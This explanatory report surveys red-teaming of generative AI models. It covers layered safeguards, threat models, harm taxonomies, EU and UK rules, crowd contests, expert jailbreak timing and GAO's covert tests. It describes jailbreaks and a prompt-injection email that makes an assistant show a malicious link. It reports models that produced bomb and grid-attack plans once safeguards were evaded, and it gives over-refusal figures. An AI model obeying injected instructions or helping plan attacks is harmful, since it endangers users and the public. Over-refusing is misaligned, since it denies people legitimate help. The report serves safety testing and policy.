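# Red-teaming generative AI models: methods, scope and what a robust refusal would take to prove

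## What red-teaming a generative model means

Red-teaming a generative AI model means trying to make it behave in ways its developer wants to prevent. The testers may be the developer's staff, outsiders or AI models, and they try to obtain anything from hate speech to help with building a weapon. Developers usually red-team a model before they release it, and some continue afterwards.

A generative model is software that produces text, images, audio or video resembling the examples it learned from. Developers build one in stages, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, a network of simple computing units processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, some of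 it dangerous. For example, a model trained on virology papers may be better at helping people misuse biology. Post-training then shapes how the model answers by having people rate its responses and rewarding the kind they rate well.

A refusal is a response that declines a request, whether the model itself declines or a separate filter blocks it. Models learn to refuse during post-training, when raters mark down harmful answers and developers add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to withstand them. These attacks are called jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. Developers can train only against failures they have examples of. Red teams supply many of these examples, but attackers then look for new failures.

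A model also needs a system around it to become a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content checks. A safeguard is any measure that stops harmful use, and many safeguards are in the system, outside the model.

### One request, several places to stop it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. The company may already have assessed the account's risk. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk, so the same request can be answered for one user and refused for another. Next, an input filter, which is a separate classifier, checks the request and can block it before the main model processes it. If the request gets through, the model can refuse. If the model complies, an output filter can withhold the answer. If the answer still reaches the user,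 the company can search past conversations for patterns that aren't visible in any single message and close the account, which may prevent further harmful answers.

Not every product has all of these layers. Developers combine them because each one lets some attacks through, an approach security specialists call defence in depth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still left about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Anthropic's main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden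 requests, though studies differ on how wide that range must be.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. The bans cover every breach of the company's terms, including use from unsupported regions, so the total is a poor guide to how many people asked for something dangerous.

When a developer publishes a model's weights for download, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks, and can often retrain it to remove its refusals.

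Safeguards can cause over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. In an experiment in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model with no added defences refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. Adding a prompt that primed it to refuse raised that to 39. Blocks by a filter also counted as refusals, since the user gets no answer either way. A model that refused everything would pass every red-team test but be useless, so a refusal rate means little without the over-refusal rate.

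### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the Prussian war game Kriegsspiel. The Prussian army adopted it in 1812, using blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

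Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency set up red teams to simulate attacks on classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, red teams began to test locks and deceive staff as well as probe networks.

Few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, and a US executive order had mentioned red-teaming eight times, defining it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". By then, AI red teams mostly typed prompts, whereas military red teams argued against plans and security red teams broke into networks.

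### Benchmarks, penetration tests and capability tests

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed prompts and scores the answers by the same rule. Red-teamers read a refusal and try something else. This makes theirs an adaptive attack, which the attacker keeps revising in response to the target, whereas a static attack stays the same whatever the target does. The distinction between benchmarks and red-teaming is less clear when developers save old attacks and reuse them. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreaks that other models had written against its earlier models. It also ran attackers that change their approach while conversing with the model over many turns. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods appeared to have missed.

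In a penetration test, hired experts look for holes in a particular computer system, whereas red-teaming in computer security starts from an adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could use. Programmers can often close a software hole with a small change to the code, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They advise treating such a weakness as a class of attacks, of which any one prompt is only an instance.

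Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do with safeguards relaxed or removed. Under an access setting that OpenAI reserves for defensive security work, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The 91.5% refusal figure instead measures how often the model refuses to give such help to someone trying to trick it. People often confuse the two kinds of test. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and found that people were using the terms interchangeably. It suggested testing a model both with and without safeguards to show what the safeguards contribute.

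A successful jailbreak does not show how much harm would follow. That depends on uplift, meaning what a user can do with the model's help that they could not do with other available tools. Red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), and reports on them rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search.

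### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Red teams began by looking for failures. Increasingly, they report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks judged to have produced the forbidden behaviour. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe this shift in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and argue that many conclusions people draw from these rates do not follow.

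Testers need to work differently depending on whether they want to find failures or estimate how often they occur. To find failures, a tester should drop a trick once it works and look for another. The main objective of existing practice, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), is to cover the whole "harm surface" of a model or system. A tester who wants to estimate a rate has to draw attacks from a stated population and stick to it, even when some of the attacks are dull. If a tester instead finds one trick that works and spends the day trying fifty variations of it, the attack success rate will be high, but the developer will have learned of only one weakness. Feffer and colleagues found something close to this in practice: some testers on a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit from the model.

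Testers can generalize from an attack success rate only if they have a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what access, skill and budget they have, and what counts as success. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a new jailbreak method succeeds in 65% of attempts and an older one in 40%. These results show that the new method is better in general only if both methods pursued comparable goals under comparable conditions and the judge's verdicts track something that matters. If testers defined harm as any response containing the word "hibiscus", for example, the definition would be precise but the verdicts would be worthless.

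OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own safety scores. It built many of its tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

### A loose term, then a narrow practice

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues studied what AI developers and researchers meant by red-teaming. They examined six public exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no consensus on scope, method or what counted as success. Exercises ranged from a single round of testing to repeated cycles. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises reportedly involved six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Some red-teaming was open-ended exploration of what a model could do. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of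 harmful behaviour.

All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", though they thought the exercises were worth doing alongside other kinds of evaluation. They relied only on public disclosures, and companies may well do more in private. Still, at CSET's workshop at the end of that year, participants from companies, government and universities agreed that no best practices existed.

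By 2025 critics had a different complaint, that red-teaming had become too narrow. Majumdar and colleagues argue that it began as a way of questioning a whole plan and has shrunk to hunting for flaws in single models. They want red teams to work on a system from its proposal, when the useful question may be whether it needs AI at all, until its retirement. Sinha and colleagues argue from a security perspective that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or the software around it. Drawing on an earlier literature review, they found that the AI red-teaming papers reported no scanning of the wider system or exploitation of its conventional software, and that the cybersecurity papers reported no exploitation of an AI component.

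There is still a decent case for testing the model alone. Testers have limited time, as CSET concedes, and they can realistically finish testing a single model. Other companies build products on the same model and may inherit its flaws, so fixing it once can help many products. Testing the model without its surrounding safeguards also shows which layer stopped an attack. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the production filters for this reason, and states that they measure only one layer. Some researchers go further and argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software, so cybersecurity's practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reject this, but Majumdar and colleagues, who also want to borrow from cybersecurity, admit that its methods may not transfer to probabilistic systems.

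The critics' argument is strongest when someone uses a test of a model as evidence that a product is safe. A system can be unsafe even if each of its components is safe, and a model that refuses every prompt may still sit behind software that leaks its users' data. A well-designed system can also include an unsafe component. For example, its filters may block a jailbreak that works on the bare model.

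### Why a clean result is hard to read

Red-teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that none does, according to CSET. A red team proves a weakness exists when it obtains the forbidden output and can reproduce it. If the team tries ten thousand prompts without success, it has shown only that those prompts fail against that version of the model in that configuration.

A model that refuses one phrasing of a request may comply with another. Testers check for this with rewording clusters, which are sets of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, but no cluster can contain every wording. After release, attackers also outnumber testers. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowdsourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

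A clean result, meaning that no attack of the kind sought succeeded, never proves that a system is safe. Developers can still use it as evidence in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. How much it adds depends on how rare the feared behaviour would be. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, for harms that would show up often, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size can be stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. For rare harms, no benchmark of feasible size is enough. Kaur found eight existing test suites adequate for the frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for the rare, catastrophic ones.

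## Choosing what to test: threat models and harm categories

A red team can report only on what it tried, so the people who plan a test shape its result before anyone writes a prompt. They choose which system to attack, which attackers to imitate, which harms to look for, and which languages and formats to cover.

They also choose how much to specify in advance. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, separates open-ended exercises, in which testers look for any unexpected risk, from targeted ones, in which they test for particular harms. Open-ended exercises can turn up harms that nobody had listed, but when they turn up nothing, it is hard to say what has been ruled out. Targeted exercises cover less but give clearer results.

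### Working backwards from the harm

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the template it uses for every threat, which they call an ontology. It has five parts:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
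- **Actor:** the person the testers imitate, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the exact steps for reproducing it.
- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that follows.

A scammer might send hidden instructions in an email to a user whose assistant summarises their messages, causing the assistant to display a malicious link. The scammer is the actor. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

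Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planners to start with impact, although it comes last in the template. Planners should ask what the system can do and where people will use it, then work backwards to the ways someone could cause harm. The same language model could help a novelist or summarise patient records, and mistakes matter far more in the second job. Planners who start from a list of attacks can waste time on ones that won't work. For example, a small model that can't read an encoding can't act on a request hidden in it. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

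The template is useful for recording a threat, but it doesn't cover the attacker's budget or patience, or when a team should stop. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that other teams take only the parts they need.

### The system and the attacker

Testers can attack a bare model, a model with filters, or a full product with its tools and data. According to OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, the benchmark works on both bare models and filtered systems, so anyone reading a score needs to know which was tested.

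Some weaknesses appear only in the full product. Microsoft's testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, which is common video software. An attacker could reach the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. But a company that sells a model to thousands of businesses can't test all of their products, and Ofcom notes that such a company's testers have to guess how customers will use the model.

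The choice of attacker is just as important. Ofcom describes three common scenarios: ordinary people who come across harmful content by accident, bad actors who set out to produce it, and people who try to evade filters, for instance with misspellings or coded language. Most safety research assumes hostile intent, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when a user gets it by accident. Their team has therefore posed as users who had lost a loved one or talked about harming themselves. It has also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and counted the men and women by hand.

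An attacker's access to the model determines which methods are worth testing. Gradient-based attacks calculate how small changes to a prompt would shift the model's output, which usually requires the model's weights. Most commercial products don't provide the weights, and Microsoft's team found that simple manual tricks often work just as well. A plan for a chat product can therefore reasonably leave gradient-based attacks until last, since they need more computation. If the developer publishes the weights, the plan has to include gradient-based attacks and attempts to retrain the model to remove its refusals.

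An expert told Ofcom that bad actors may spend hours on one attempt, which testers often can't do. Another said that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to reach, because typical users don't go that far. That is sensible if the threat model is about typical users, but 20 exchanges is not much of an obstacle for someone trying to build a weapon.

### Where harm categories come from

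Planners usually take their harm categories from existing sources. Ofcom lists three: in-house risk assessments, users' complaints about earlier versions, and the law. The UK's Online Safety Act, for example, names pornography and content on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders as especially harmful to children. Company policy is another source. When Snap hired hackers to attack its image tools, it gave them about a hundred descriptions of forbidden images, based on its terms of service and community guidelines.

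Planners can also borrow one of many public taxonomies. Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* includes one with 14 areas and another with 8. Two of the best known have 12 categories each but serve different purposes. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, helps organisations manage every kind of risk from generative AI. Its categories include environmental damage and opaque supply chains, which no prompt can test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, wrote the AILuminate hazard list to help judges mark models' answers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) groups the hazards as physical, non-physical and dependent on context.

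The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a third list, for the most advanced models. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

All three lists cover weapons of mass destruction, but they draw the line in different places:

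- **MLCommons** counts answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" the creation and use of such weapons, as the AI Alliance summarises the rule. AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* shows that the category also includes high-yield explosives.
- **NIST** is concerned with easier access to dangerous information or design capabilities, for CBRN weapons "or other dangerous materials or agents".
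- **The EU code** covers the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, which includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could do.

Two teams could give a model the same prompts, get the same answers and report different attack success rates because they use different harm categories. A model that praises a chemical attack but gives no technical help breaks the MLCommons rule by endorsing the use of a chemical weapon, but it hardly lowers a barrier in the EU's sense. Helping someone build a very large conventional bomb is a violation in the same MLCommons category, but the EU's weapons category doesn't mention explosives, and under NIST's it depends on how broadly the judge reads "other dangerous materials".

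The gap is wider for self-harm. MLCommons has a category for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. NIST includes recommendations to self-harm in its broad category of dangerous, violent or hateful content, but leaves out eating disorders. Self-harm is not among the EU's four named risks, so a developer would have to test how its chatbot answers a suicidal teenager only if its own assessment identified the problem as a systemic risk.

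### Languages, formats and deliberate gaps

AILuminate is a good example of a test with clearly stated limits. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes more than 24,000 prompts, half of them private, that imitate malicious or vulnerable users. Ghosh and colleagues state that version 1.0 covers text exchanges in English with general-purpose chatbots, each limited to one prompt and one answer. A buyer can therefore learn little from a top grade about a voice assistant in Hindi. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the test can't detect harms that develop over a long conversation.

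Researchers only partly know whether refusals carry over to other languages. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models had safety training only in English, but their refusals held up surprisingly well in the other three languages. These languages all have plenty of text online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less still need to be tested.

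Translating English prompts is also a poor substitute for local knowledge. Ofcom describes an exercise in which experts at the safety company ActiveFence produced more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, written or translated by native speakers. To test for hate speech in Bengali, they used the phrases of Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists who attack Hindus. A translator working from an American list of slurs would be unlikely to think of these phrases.

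Some gaps in testing are unavoidable. For instance, testers in the UK can't directly check whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material, because making such material is a crime.

### Dual-use requests

It is hardest to decide what counts as harmful when a request is useful to both attackers and defenders. A programmer who asks a model to find the security flaws in some code may want to fix them or exploit them, and the request can look the same either way.

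Anthropic had to draw this line for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model's filters to sort cybersecurity requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
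| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

A test of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters doesn't cover other topics. If a tester gets the model to help with a scam that involves no malware, the tester hasn't bypassed those filters, though a different filter may have failed.

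The precautionary blocking in the third class is part of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The larger margin causes more over-refusal, but an attacker who gets slightly past the filter will probably reach only something harmless.

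A safety margin also gives testers two ways to count successful attacks. They can count every request that gets past a filter that should have stopped it, or only those that produce something dangerous. The difference mattered within days of Fable 5's release, when Amazon researchers got the model to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had only got the model to do routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

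Amazon's attack succeeded by the first way of counting, but Anthropic has a good case that it failed by the second, at least for finding the flaws. The case is weaker for the exploit code, because Anthropic's list puts all exploit writing in the high-risk class but includes finding flaws only if other models can't easily find them. Anthropic published the detailed list after the dispute, so Amazon's researchers couldn't have planned their test around it. Anthropic still added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

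The severity of a jailbreak can change even if the model stays the same. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so Anthropic would give the same jailbreak its lowest severity rating.

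Anthropic has also deliberately changed which requests it blocks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. In August it began allowing everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and the number of diverted requests fell by about 85% in its tests. It still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. A tester who got Fable 5 to explain a lab result in July might have reported a bypass, but by the end of August this was ordinary use. Test reports therefore need to give the date and the policy version as well as the model's name.

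### From one sentence to a test plan

Ofcom works through a fictional example of a large social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot able to produce text and images. Suppose the service's policy is "The chatbot must not promote eating disorders." Nobody can test the chatbot against that policy as written, because people will disagree about whether a low-calorie recipe breaks it.

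Ofcom's fictional team first agrees on a definition of harmful content with a specialist in eating disorders. It collects examples of content that does and doesn't meet the definition, and decides to cover anorexia, bulimia and binge eating. It then chooses personas to imitate. One is a child who asks about exercise, food or celebrities and comes across harmful content by accident. Another is a child with an eating disorder who uses code words to look for it. Both need only the ordinary chat window.

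In each attack, the team tries to get the chatbot to produce text or an image that promotes an eating disorder. The attack succeeds if the reply meets the agreed definition, and the team uses automated classifiers to check this. The team writes the first prompts by hand and uses a language model to produce variations, for a total of 10,000 prompts. Ofcom estimates that the work takes 143 person-days, from assembling the team to writing the report. Ten technologists running the tests for a week account for 50 of those days. The estimate excludes computing costs and repairs.

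The fictional team in the example still needs a safety threshold and a list of exclusions. Elsewhere in the paper, Ofcom advises testers to set a threshold above which they will call a model unsafe. If the team chose 0.1%, it would be accepting up to ten harmful replies in 10,000. It might exclude languages other than English, conversations that continue for weeks, and adults who want to mass-produce harmful content. These may be reasonable omissions for a first test, provided that the report states them.

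In Ofcom's story, the chatbot fails, and it is more likely to produce distressing images than harmful text. If all of the harmful replies had been images and the team had tested only text, it would have recorded no successful attacks. The team could have truthfully reported a clean result, and children would still have seen the images after launch.

Microsoft's team found a real case of this problem in a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when testers put the instructions in an image. If they had tested only text prompts, the model would have looked much safer than it was.

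### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU has the most detailed rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The European Commission says this applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. As CSET explains, these companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but following it is not conclusive proof.

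Companies that sign the code accept several limits on how narrowly they can set the scope of a test:

- **Harms:** They must assess the four named risks, and search for other systemic risks that their model could pose. Some of the testing has to be open-ended.
- **Attackers:** Their testers must be as good at getting results out of the model as the people likely to misuse it.
- **System:** The code covers models, but the tests must match how people will use them, including the tools they will have.
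- **Safeguards:** They must test these against attacks such as jailbreaks and retraining. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify release, the more thoroughly it has to test it.
- **Resources:** Testers need adequate computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most tests, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But the code sets no minimum number of attacks or common pass mark. Companies must write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could still test very different things.

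The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

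Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A developer that sells an image generator in the EU would now be unwise to leave non-consensual sexual images out of its tests.

Britain's Online Safety Act, by contrast, requires social media and search services to assess the risks of illegal content and content harmful to children, including risks from their generative AI features, but does not specify how. Ofcom's July 2024 paper recommended ten good practices, such as defining the harm clearly and being prepared to cancel a launch, but at that point Ofcom had not decided whether to include red-teaming in its formal guidance. Like Ofcom's recommendations, NIST's framework is voluntary.

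## Testing by people

People did nearly all the attacking in early red-teaming exercises, and they still invent many of the tricks that automated tests later replay. Their findings depend a good deal on who they are and how much time they have.

### How an exercise runs

Organisers start by recruiting testers. Commercial developers say they employ experts in fields such as cybersecurity and responsible AI, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Others choose testers for their temperament. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative models or work closely with those who do. One of them said his company seeks out aggressive users, places them among its professional testers and asks them to be disruptive.

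The organisers then brief the testers on what counts as success and which topics are off limits. A narrow briefing can determine what they find. Another interviewee, an outside expert testing a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any of them. These prompts might not have shown whether the bot gave dangerous medical advice.

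Testers with an ordinary account face the same checks as any customer, but they often can't tell which safeguard stopped them. A developer can instead give them a version without filters, or show them which filter was triggered. This speeds up the search for attacks, though an outsider may have more trouble finding the same attacks.

Sessions range from under an hour at a public event to several working days for a professional. In a short session, most people try tricks they already know. As they work, testers should save the whole conversation, the date, the model version and the settings, because someone else will have to reproduce any failure and the model can answer the same prompt differently the next time.

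Afterwards, the testers explain to the engineers what they tried and why they think it worked. The engineers make a fix and the testers attack again. Microsoft's red team calls this a break-fix cycle. A good retest includes more than the original prompt, since a new filter may recognise only the wording in the report. It also includes harmless requests, to check that the fix hasn't made the model refuse more of them.

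### Who does the testing

| Testers | What they tend to find | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff teams | Flaws that take inside access or knowledge of the system | Attacks their colleagues haven't thought of either |
| Domain specialists | Answers that are accurate enough to be dangerous | Unusual prompting tricks, and how ordinary users behave |
| Paid crowds | Common failures across many everyday topics | Attacks that take expertise or many hours |
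| Public contests | New tricks in large numbers, on many models at once | Harms too dangerous to put before the public |
| Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for specified flaws | Determined attacks on one safeguard | Anything outside the bounty's terms |

Staff have better access than outside testers, but familiarity can narrow their thinking. A researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how their coworkers trained a model look for bugs that follow from the training, which is where those coworkers have already prepared defences.

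Specialists miss different problems. In the same study, psychologists advised the makers of a therapy chatbot. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound by clinical standards, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot sent them. A psychologist can judge whether an answer would harm a patient, but may not foresee what patients will type to a chatbot. A team that wants both kinds of knowledge usually has to pair specialists with people who are good at prompting.

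### From paid crowds to public contests

The best-known early study of crowd testing is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They paid 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. In each attack, a worker held an open-ended conversation with a model and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, the model gave two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success.

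The study compared models of three sizes and four kinds of safety treatment. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, but plain models did not. Models that generated several replies and returned the least harmful one were the hardest to attack, though often because they gave evasive replies. The crowdworkers made enough attacks to reveal these differences, but they were less suited to judging whether technical advice about a weapon was correct.

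In August 2023 DEF CON hosted a public red-teaming event in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people spent 50 minutes each attacking language models from eight companies, without knowing which model was which. They chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to state something false as fact. They held more than 17,000 conversations, and the judges accepted roughly 15% as successes. This rate mixes easy challenges with hard ones, and people trying to collect points in 50 minutes have an incentive to choose the easy ones. The event was more useful for showing that people with no background in AI could find failures than for measuring how often attacks succeed.

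Contests have since become a permanent operation. The security company Gray Swan has run 19 of them in its Arena since September 2024, involving 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking, so a developer's reputation can't influence which ones they focus on. Gray Swan then uses their attacks in its own tests of new models.

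Gray Swan's latest contest ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and covered 24 models. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Gray Swan counts each message from a user as an attempt, so these rates understate a persistent user's chance of success. If every message had an independent 0.3% chance of working, someone who sent 500 would have a 78% chance of at least one success. The 78% is only illustrative, because real messages aren't independent. Contestants learn from each refusal, and some people never succeed.

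Skill matters too. In a Gray Swan tally covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 contestants, about a quarter, broke any model. Together they made 157,308 breaks, an average of 133 each. A contest result therefore depends heavily on whether the best few hundred attackers took part, and on whether the prizes were worth their time.

### How long an expert needs

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. A technique counts only if it reliably produces accurate harmful information across a task that takes many exchanges.

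*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long. The institute had still broken every model it had tried.

The effort needed to break a model also varies by topic. One model took about five hours to break on the biological misuse requests its developer had worked hardest to block, and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Across the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes these differences to investment in filters and extra training. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, models that scored higher on a hard science test were only slightly more resistant to attack, so developers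 can't rely on greater capability alone to make models safer.

Time is a rough measure, as Davies says. The seven-hour figure is for a team that has done this work for two years and has its own collection of techniques. A beginner might never succeed, but once somebody publishes the jailbreak, the next person needs only the time it takes to copy it. The measure is best for comparing models that the same team attacked, though even then the team gets better between attempts.

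Those figures date from December 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. Models were still eventually failing in August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had been used to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. Research by one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques.

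### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators set out to learn what an ordinary customer could get from the most popular chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to look into malicious uses of AI. GAO released the results on November 18 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the four most-used platforms, based on usage statistics, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It labelled the platforms A to D and did not publish which letter stood for which company.

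According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, the investigators used individual accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on free accounts and later paid for subscriptions to three of the platforms to get higher usage limits. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then adapted each new message to the previous answer, and this worked. A test limited to the prewritten prompts would have given all four platforms a clean result.

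GAO planned to stop each test when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. All four suggested a method and specific targets in major US cities. Both bomb plans also gave an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans gave only a season.

GAO then checked the plans against the real world, which few red teams do. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and found and photographed suggested materials. They built no device, and for reasons of safety and time they did not verify every step. GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out, whether or not the attack would then succeed.

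Each platform's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but GAO got around them with what it calls common techniques, which it left out of the report. One company suspended the investigators' account only after the testing had ended.

#### What one test per platform can show

GAO tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Each success proves that a failure existed in that product at that time, but shows very little about how often such attempts succeed. A single success is reasonably compatible with any true success rate from about 5%, or one attempt in twenty, to 100%.

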